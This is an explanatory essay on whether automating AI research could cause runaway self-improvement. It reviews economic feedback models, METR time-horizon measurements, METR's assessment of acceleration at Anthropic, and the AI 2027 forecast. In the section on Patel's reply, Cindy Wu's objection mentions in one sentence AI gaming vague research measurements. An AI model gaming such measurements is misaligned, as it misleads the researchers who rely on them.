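The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the growing difficulty of research will outweigh the gains from automating it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the first fish are easy to catch but the rest are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in who works on them.

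*Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay on the site Interconnects, takes a similar view. It revives the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence would make further advances harder.

These are arguments that β is large. But the standard model already includes diminishing returns, and growth still accelerates if λ is larger than β. In the example with r at 1.39, each doubling of software quality requires twice as much research as the last one but takes less time.

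One of Thorstad's own examples shows why the comparison matters. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold. Moore's law did not run away because better chips did not automatically produce more chip researchers. (Nor could AI researchers alone have repeated the feat, since chip progress also needs factories and materials.)

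The same caution applies to a newer estimate by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. According to Noah Smith's November 2026 summary of the debate on his blog, Noahpinion, they show that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of the feedback loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. That conclusion is reasonable, but costs rise whenever β is above zero, and the finding counts strongly against an explosion only if β is larger than λ.

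Thorstad also disputes the idea that smarter machines will be proportionally better at designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers defends it by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to do what he did, so intelligence is not the same as the ability to design machines.

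This is a good objection to Chalmers, but the standard model doesn't depend on his assumption. In that model, research effort grows because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, even if none of them is smarter.

Thorstad argues that extraordinary growth claims require extraordinary evidence. Low confidence was right when supporters had little more than examples like Turing. Estimates of r now fall on both sides of 1, so the data don't provide the evidence he requires, but they don't justify dismissing the possibility of such growth either.

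### How strong the loop is today

Full automation is a limiting case. While people still do part of the work, software that is 1% better raises total research effort by less than 1%. Call that percentage s. The condition for accelerating growth is then

r × s > 1,

and the standard model is the case where s = 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate s using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI systems. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point. Using speed-ups reported by AI engineers, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Doubling software efficiency therefore raises research effort only about 1.5-fold, so r × s is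 roughly 0.6.

They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the 9% has been rising lately. The conclusion also depends on r. If software improves tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, which the loop already exceeds. If it improves only 2.5-fold, the threshold is about 18%.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, finds a much larger gap. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Smith's blog, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to Smith's summary of the reasoning, OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also sees no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

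The model by Cunningham's group, which a chart in Naam's post links to, can produce either gap. The group suggests estimating s from budgets as well as from the engineers' reports. In the budget method, the effect of better AI on research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If that share is 10%, r × s is between 0.1 and 0.2, which is five to ten times too weak. If it is 100%, r × s is between 1 and 2.

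No company has published its share. It is probably rising fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. People still do most of the research, so even someone who thinks the loop will run away once they don't would expect it to be weak today.

Naam's estimate is therefore mainly about the current value of s. He doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would produce runaway progress, but that claim depends on r, so it needs his separate argument that progress keeps getting harder. He also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

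### More researchers or better ones

In the standard model, enough researchers can make up for any lack of talent. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, points out the implausible implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His alternative divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly, because neither can replace the other. If only efficiency improves, companies get more AI researchers who can do the same tasks as before, and the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips is spread over more tasks, so each gets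 less computing power.

Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. At that value, AI that did half of all research tasks could raise output at most sixfold, however many copies a company ran. If AI did 90% of tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. So growth can keep accelerating without AI doing every task, if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough.

Capability and efficiency each have their own returns ratio, and both ratios must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled every four to seven months. Combining this with data on how long research tasks take people, he gets a ratio of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency,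 which is close to what r measures in the standard model, he gets 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

When Tadepalli drew values at random from these ranges, an intelligence explosion followed in 49% of cases. It followed in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% mainly reflects ignorance, since better data on the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove almost half of the uncertainty.

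These results also depend on λ, since large numbers of AI researchers might get in one another's way. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more repetition and loss as people apply more agents and computing power to a problem. Naam has argued in a follow-up post that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. Copies of one model may also duplicate work more than people with different training do, which would make λ lower for AI researchers than historical estimates suggest.

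### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. AI research also uses chips to test ideas, and a company with a million AI researchers and no more chips than before might just have a longer queue of untested ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% went into the final training of models it released.

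A simple extension of the model assigns a share w of research effort to researchers and the rest to experiments, so that doubling the number of researchers multiplies effort by 2^w. If AI supplies all the researchers but the number of experiments stays fixed, s equals w. With r at 1.39, growth accelerates only if w is above 0.72. Another estimate in the same collection puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models. If spending is a good guide to importance, w is about one third and r × s is about 0.46, well below the 1 needed for growth to accelerate.

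People who expect an explosion reply that the number of experiments would not stay fixed, because the better algorithms that Forethought expects to shorten experiments would also let the same chips run more of them. If doubling software quality doubles the number of useful experiments, s returns to 1 and only r determines whether growth accelerates. With researchers' share at one third and r at 1.39, growth would accelerate only if each 1% improvement in software raised the number of experiments by at least 0.58%.

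Whether better algorithms let researchers run more experiments depends on what they need to test. Training a small model to a fixed standard takes less computing power as algorithms improve, so a company can run more tests of that kind. But the number of tests it can run of how an idea behaves in the largest models stays about the same, because those models use all the computing power available. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear how much the computing power needed for experiments rises with the size of the final training run.

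It is also unclear how easily extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive. In the worst case, one cannot replace the other at all. Progress would then depend entirely on experiments, and their number would have to grow by more than 0.72% for each 1% improvement in software.

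Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be for companies to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The same dispute affects how people interpret recent progress. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics attribute the growth in Anthropic's capabilities to spending on computing power, which they say is growing even faster. If they are right, the progress shows little about what automated researchers could do with a fixed number of chips.

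### Patel's reply

In a November 2026 essay that Smith quotes at length, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI is about to become very good at AI research, for the same reasons that it suddenly became very good at mathematics. Both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from different areas, and researchers in both can often check whether an answer is right. Patel says AI systems already work at about ten times human speed. Since they also work nights and weekends, each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person. He expects such systems to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

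Patel's claim is about E, the amount of research effort, and does not require r to be above 1. Suppose that r is only 0.7, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1, so that growth slows as software improves. Suppose also that efficiency has been tripling every year, automation multiplies research effort by 50 overnight, and computing power does not limit experiments. The growth rate then jumps about 15-fold before it starts to fall. After a year, software is about 400 times as efficient, which would have taken five and a half years at the old pace. Patel could therefore be roughly right about that year even if sceptics are right about diminishing returns.

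Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measurements that AI cannot game, and that good measurements require good data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies by naming several general measures of progress, including how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves.

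On data, Patel cites a study he commissioned with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. Patel expects AI to be able to take over this work because it is ordinary work for machine-learning researchers.

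That answers the objection better for pretraining than for other skills. A model that predicts text well may still lack abilities that are hard to measure, and Patel agrees that today's systems are worse than people at almost everything. He expects the gap to close because good learning methods are general. Researchers developed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images and many other things.

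Cunningham and colleagues are less sure that gains would spread. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could cause a "growth spurt" that soon stops. For example, if AI improves only a step that uses half of the computing power for training, Amdahl's law limits the total gain to a factor of two. Progress could also be fast in the narrow abilities that improve algorithms but slow in those that matter to the rest of the economy. In the model, s could be high for a while and then fall. Patel's argument gives good reasons to expect s to start high, but it does not show that s would stay high.

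### Feedback through hardware and the economy

So far, the number of chips has been held fixed. Over a longer period, AI could also help design better chips, and the money it earns could pay for more of them. The National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the standard model to a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

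Their condition combines all the sectors in a square table. Each entry is the percentage by which progress in one sector speeds up when another gets 1% better. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. With only one sector, the eigenvalue is the feedback exponent p, so the condition becomes the familiar p > 1.

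Links between sectors can make growth accelerate even when each sector on its own would slow down. Suppose that software has an exponent of 0.8 and hardware one of 0.5, that 1% better hardware speeds up software progress by 0.4%, and that 1% better software speeds up hardware progress by 0.3%. Growth in the pair accelerates because the product of the links, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, is greater than the product of the two exponents' shortfalls from 1, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the 0.3 were 0.2, the product of the links would be 0.08 and growth would slow.

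Evidence that r is below 1 for software therefore does not rule out acceleration, which weakens the argument that Thorstad, Naam, and Garicano and Imas make from diminishing returns. Davidson and colleagues identify two ways automation can offset those returns. Research sectors can help one another, as in the example, and higher output can fund more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as AI took over tasks quickly enough.

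The six years depend on that simulation's assumptions, and chips and factories are slower to improve than software. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops that run through the economy to be slower for the same reason. They find little direct evidence so far that AI has raised total output much, though a single company's revenue can already pay for more chips without affecting the wider economy. That link is also indirect for now, because AI companies get most of their money from investors betting on future progress. If those investors lost confidence, the economic loop would weaken long before anyone learned whether r was above 1.

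## Whether measured AI progress is speeding up

Nobody has measured the returns ratio well enough to say whether fully automated research would lead to runaway growth. But if AI is already speeding up its own development, capabilities should be improving faster, and several groups have looked for this. Most find that progress has sped up since about 2024. They disagree about how much, why, and whether the growth rate is still rising or rose once and then settled.

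### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

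The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works on it, and agents are usually several times faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

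METR's first study, in March 2025, covered models released since 2019. The best had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Later figures show faster growth. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend since 2024 with a larger set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks in November.

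| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026, harder tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The growth rate has roughly doubled since the first study. But METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is the same as the 109 days it estimated in January using the old tasks. This looks more like one increase in the growth rate around 2024, followed by steady exponential growth, than a rate that keeps rising. The match could be partly luck, because the sets of tasks differ. Changing the tasks in January shortened the estimated doubling time from 109 to 89 days, mainly because some estimates for older models fell and some for newer ones rose.

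The most likely cause of a single increase in the pace of progress is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Companies use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found that progress on three sped up at about that time. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The fourth showed no speedup, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Progress may have accelerated less in work that is harder to check.

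Two early predictions of a slowdown have not come true so far. A blog post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, argued that the tenfold yearly growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Growth was still tenfold a year in November 2026. In February, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and placed its inflection point, after which each month should add fewer hours than the last, at 6 June 2025. Monthly gains have grown since that date. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, the best horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026), or about 0.7 hours a month. By May 2026 it was about 16 hours, a gain of about two hours a month.

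### How reliable the horizons are

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for one model. The upper end is 13 times the lower end, a gap equivalent to more than a year of progress at the current pace. The interval was wide because there were too few long tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Newer tasks have extended the measurable range, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

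The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons, since multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. Horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

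A bigger problem is that equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two minutes and 30 minutes, tasks that take humans longer were barely harder for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

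In roughly 2023 and 2024, the leading models went through a range of METR's chart where doublings required smaller gains in ability. Doublings since then have represented larger gains, so the recent acceleration probably looks stronger on Fithian's scale than on METR's chart.

### Inside Anthropic

Time horizons can show that progress has sped up, but not whether AI caused it. In the autumn of 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating this. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

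The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's score had been rising in a fairly straight line. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

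Unreleased models account for much of the difference between this estimate and what outsiders can see. From the public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump with no lasting change in pace. Three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 make that much harder to defend.

According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The published part of the argument mostly rules out other causes. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped progress up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought they could not explain why it lasted. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

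Staff gave much larger figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These ratings came from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high. But a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged roughly doubles the overall speed.

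Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said of AI's effect that "it's hard to say exactly how much". The 80% figure is an informed judgement by people who saw the data, and outsiders can't reproduce it.

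The evidence that the growth rate has risen is fairly strong, but the evidence that it is still rising is weaker. METR compared the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it, and two averages can't show whether the rate kept changing. There are some hints that it did, since the estimate was only about 1.7 before METR included the newest internal models, and METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

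### Why Naam sees no runaway acceleration

In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at about 16 hours. That month, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cited a graph by Naam, who estimated that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. The graph uses the public Epoch Capabilities Index rather than METR's time horizons, and it shows Mythos close to the existing trend. Marcus added that 50% success is a low bar and that METR's tasks cover only software.

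Anthropic's version of the index seemed to give a different answer. According to a passage quoted in a comment on Benjamin Todd's newsletter, Mythos represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months on that version, and Anthropic probably uses more tests. The commenter thought this was a misunderstanding, because both estimates use the same data points from Anthropic. If so, the estimates differ because people analysed the scores differently, not because they chose different tests.

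In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He found that the tasks AI could complete were far shorter in practice than on benchmarks, and that the gap was growing. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

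OpenAI's data can support both sides of this question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks without help. The first two rows below are its estimates. The last two come from drawing a logistic curve, the kind METR uses, through those two points for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
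| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% time horizon (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double. The agents improved greatly on long tasks but apparently little on short ones. The last row is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates well beyond the tasks OpenAI reported, but it is consistent with Naam's finding. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

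The time horizon on OpenAI's work is also only about two hours, a twelfth of the 27 hours that the best public models reach on METR's tasks. Success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do on its own in a research company. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because people there still direct the work and AI mostly assists them. A company can move twice as fast with assistants that fail half the time. But a doubled pace doesn't mean that the loop sustains itself, because research could double in speed and stay there if each further improvement in AI added less than the last.

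### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, started a public dispute over the shape of the time-horizon curve. One of its two timeline methods extended METR's trend until AI could do the work of the best human programmers. In one version of that method, horizons grew superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

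The forecasters gave two reasons for this. Going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. And an AI that could do every task people can, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The pseudonymous critic titotal objected in a June 2025 post that the curve reaches infinity on nearly the same date whatever AI can do now. The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) from three starting points.

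| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 1 minute | 4.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 second | 6.4 years | 2.9 years |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, starting at one second instead of one hour delays the forecast date by almost four years. The delay is about one year if each doubling takes less time than the last. The date in that second case depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly on how good AI is today, and titotal thought the forecasters had little evidence for that shape.

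The critic also argued that the curve fitted METR's earlier data badly, but this objection is somewhat weaker. Traced back from a one-hour horizon in early 2025, the curve with a four-month doubling reaches two seconds, roughly GPT-2's horizon, in early 2018, about a year before GPT-2 came out. This miss is too small to rule out some shortening of the doubling time.

The authors accepted some of the criticisms and revised their model, but still thought superexponential growth was plausible, mainly because of the argument about skills.

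Starting from one hour in March 2025, the curve with shrinking doublings reaches about 96 hours by November 2026. Steady four-month doublings give 32 hours, and the old seven-month trend gives seven. METR puts the best public models at up to 27 hours. That favours steady growth at the four-month rate, although some of METR's published intervals extend nearly to 96 hours, and the companies' internal models are better than the public ones.

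The AI Futures Project nevertheless shortened its forecast in November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Mother Jones reports that Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would be happening "in 2027 after all".

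METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was the main new evidence. It is a better basis than the 10% assumption because it measures the feedback directly instead of inferring it from the shape of a benchmark curve. But it is one estimate from one company, with a wide interval, and the forecast also assumes that the speed-up will keep growing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and noted that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the dates dramatically.

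### What an infinite horizon would mean

Suppose an agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of 10% per hour of task. Its 50% horizon, the task length it completes half the time, is then 6.9 hours. If the rate then falls by one percentage point each month, the horizon is 13.9 hours after five months and 69 hours after nine. After ten months the agent makes no fatal mistakes, and its horizon is infinite.

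In this example, the same agent's horizon follows a hyperbola to a literal singularity while its error rate falls in a straight line to zero. The infinite horizon means only that the agent has become perfectly reliable at the kind of task in the test. It could still fail at every other kind of task, and reaching the singularity would not make it more intelligent.

Under METR's definition, an agent can have an infinite time horizon without being perfectly reliable. If an agent succeeded at 60% of tasks regardless of length, its curve would never cross the 50% mark that defines the horizon. A comment on Todd's newsletter similarly suggests that an infinite horizon might reflect the measurement more than the agent's skill.

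The computer scientist Toby Walsh and Ord have both pointed out that capability, like playing strength in chess, can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI has equal steps. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody knows whether the step from a one-hour horizon to a two-hour horizon is as large as the step from one week to two. Without a unit like the degree, he thinks, there is a fact about whether a particular score is growing exponentially, but not about whether "capability" is.

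Whether measured progress is speeding up can depend on the unit, which limits what the measurements can show about a singularity. The time a company takes to make a fixed improvement doesn't depend on the unit. If going from 40 to 50 on some index used to take two years and a company now does it in one, relabelling the scores makes no difference. But a company only goes from 40 to 50 once, so to say that its progress has doubled in speed, one has to compare 40 to 50 with 50 to 60 and assume that the two steps are equally large. METR's comparison at Anthropic also relies on that assumption.

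### How much evidence would show acceleration

Suppose the measurement problem went away and researchers could see every improvement in AI software as it happened. Li and her co-authors calculated how many they would need to see. In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive at random, each makes software better by the same percentage h, and better software makes the next improvement arrive sooner. After each one, the logarithm of the arrival rate rises by

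ℓ = 0.39 × ln(1 + h),

where 0.39 is the value of λ − β they use for illustration. An observer has to decide between ℓ = 0, which gives steady exponential growth, and this positive value, which leads to a singularity. The number of improvements needed is approximately

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3).

Here z depends on the error rates the observer accepts. If the chances of a false alarm and of a missed acceleration are both 5%, z is 1.645.

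The cube root comes from the way evidence builds up. A random wait varies by about as much as its average length, so one short wait is weak evidence of acceleration. But the effect of acceleration grows with every improvement, making the kth wait shorter by about k × ℓ in logarithmic terms. After n waits, the signal is about ℓ × √(n³/3) times as large as the noise. Setting this ratio equal to 2z, one z for each kind of error, gives the formula.

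If each improvement is 10%, then ℓ = 0.0372 and n is about 29. If each is 1%, then ℓ = 0.00388 and n is about 129. Smaller improvements help the observer because more of them arrive in a given time. At Li's starting pace, equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the 129 improvements of 1% would take about 6.6 months and make software 3.6 times as good. The 29 improvements of 10% would take about 11 months and make it 16 times as good. The model reaches infinity after about 17 months, so the observer would have about ten months' notice with 1% improvements and six with 10% improvements.

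These numbers are a best case, because the formula assumes that the observer knows the starting rate and the exact value ℓ would have under acceleration. If the observer also had to estimate the starting rate from the same improvements, the numbers would rise by about 60%, to roughly 45 and 205. Weaker feedback is much harder to detect. With an exponent of 0.07 instead of 0.39 (a returns ratio of 1.07), the observer would need about 90 improvements of 10%, and software would by then be about 5,000 times as good.

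The test also has only two possible results, but progress can follow more than two patterns. Growth that moved once from one steady rate to a faster one, as METR's time horizons suggest, would look like acceleration in data that covered the change. So would a double exponential, which never becomes infinite in finite time. By Ord's theorem, a singularity also requires the rounds of research to keep getting shorter without limit, and no finite stretch of data can show that they will.

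In Li's model, even for an observer who knows every parameter, uncertainty about the singularity's date shrinks only in proportion to the time left. With 10% improvements, the standard deviation is always about 14% of the remaining time. If the observer is unsure of the exponent and it could be any small positive number, a singularity is still certain in the model, but the average wait for it is infinite because the smallest exponents produce enormous delays.

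Real observers see much less than the model assumes. Li and her co-authors point out that outsiders see manuscripts, experiments and model releases, not each useful idea and when it arrived. Each release combines many ideas, which hides the intervals between them. OpenAI has published how much its researchers use coding agents, but neither usage nor the number of experiments measures research effort as the standard model defines it. The companies could create the record the test needs by logging the date and size of each improvement to their training methods. At Anthropic, METR saw historical data on algorithmic efficiency that may come close to such a record, but the public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative.
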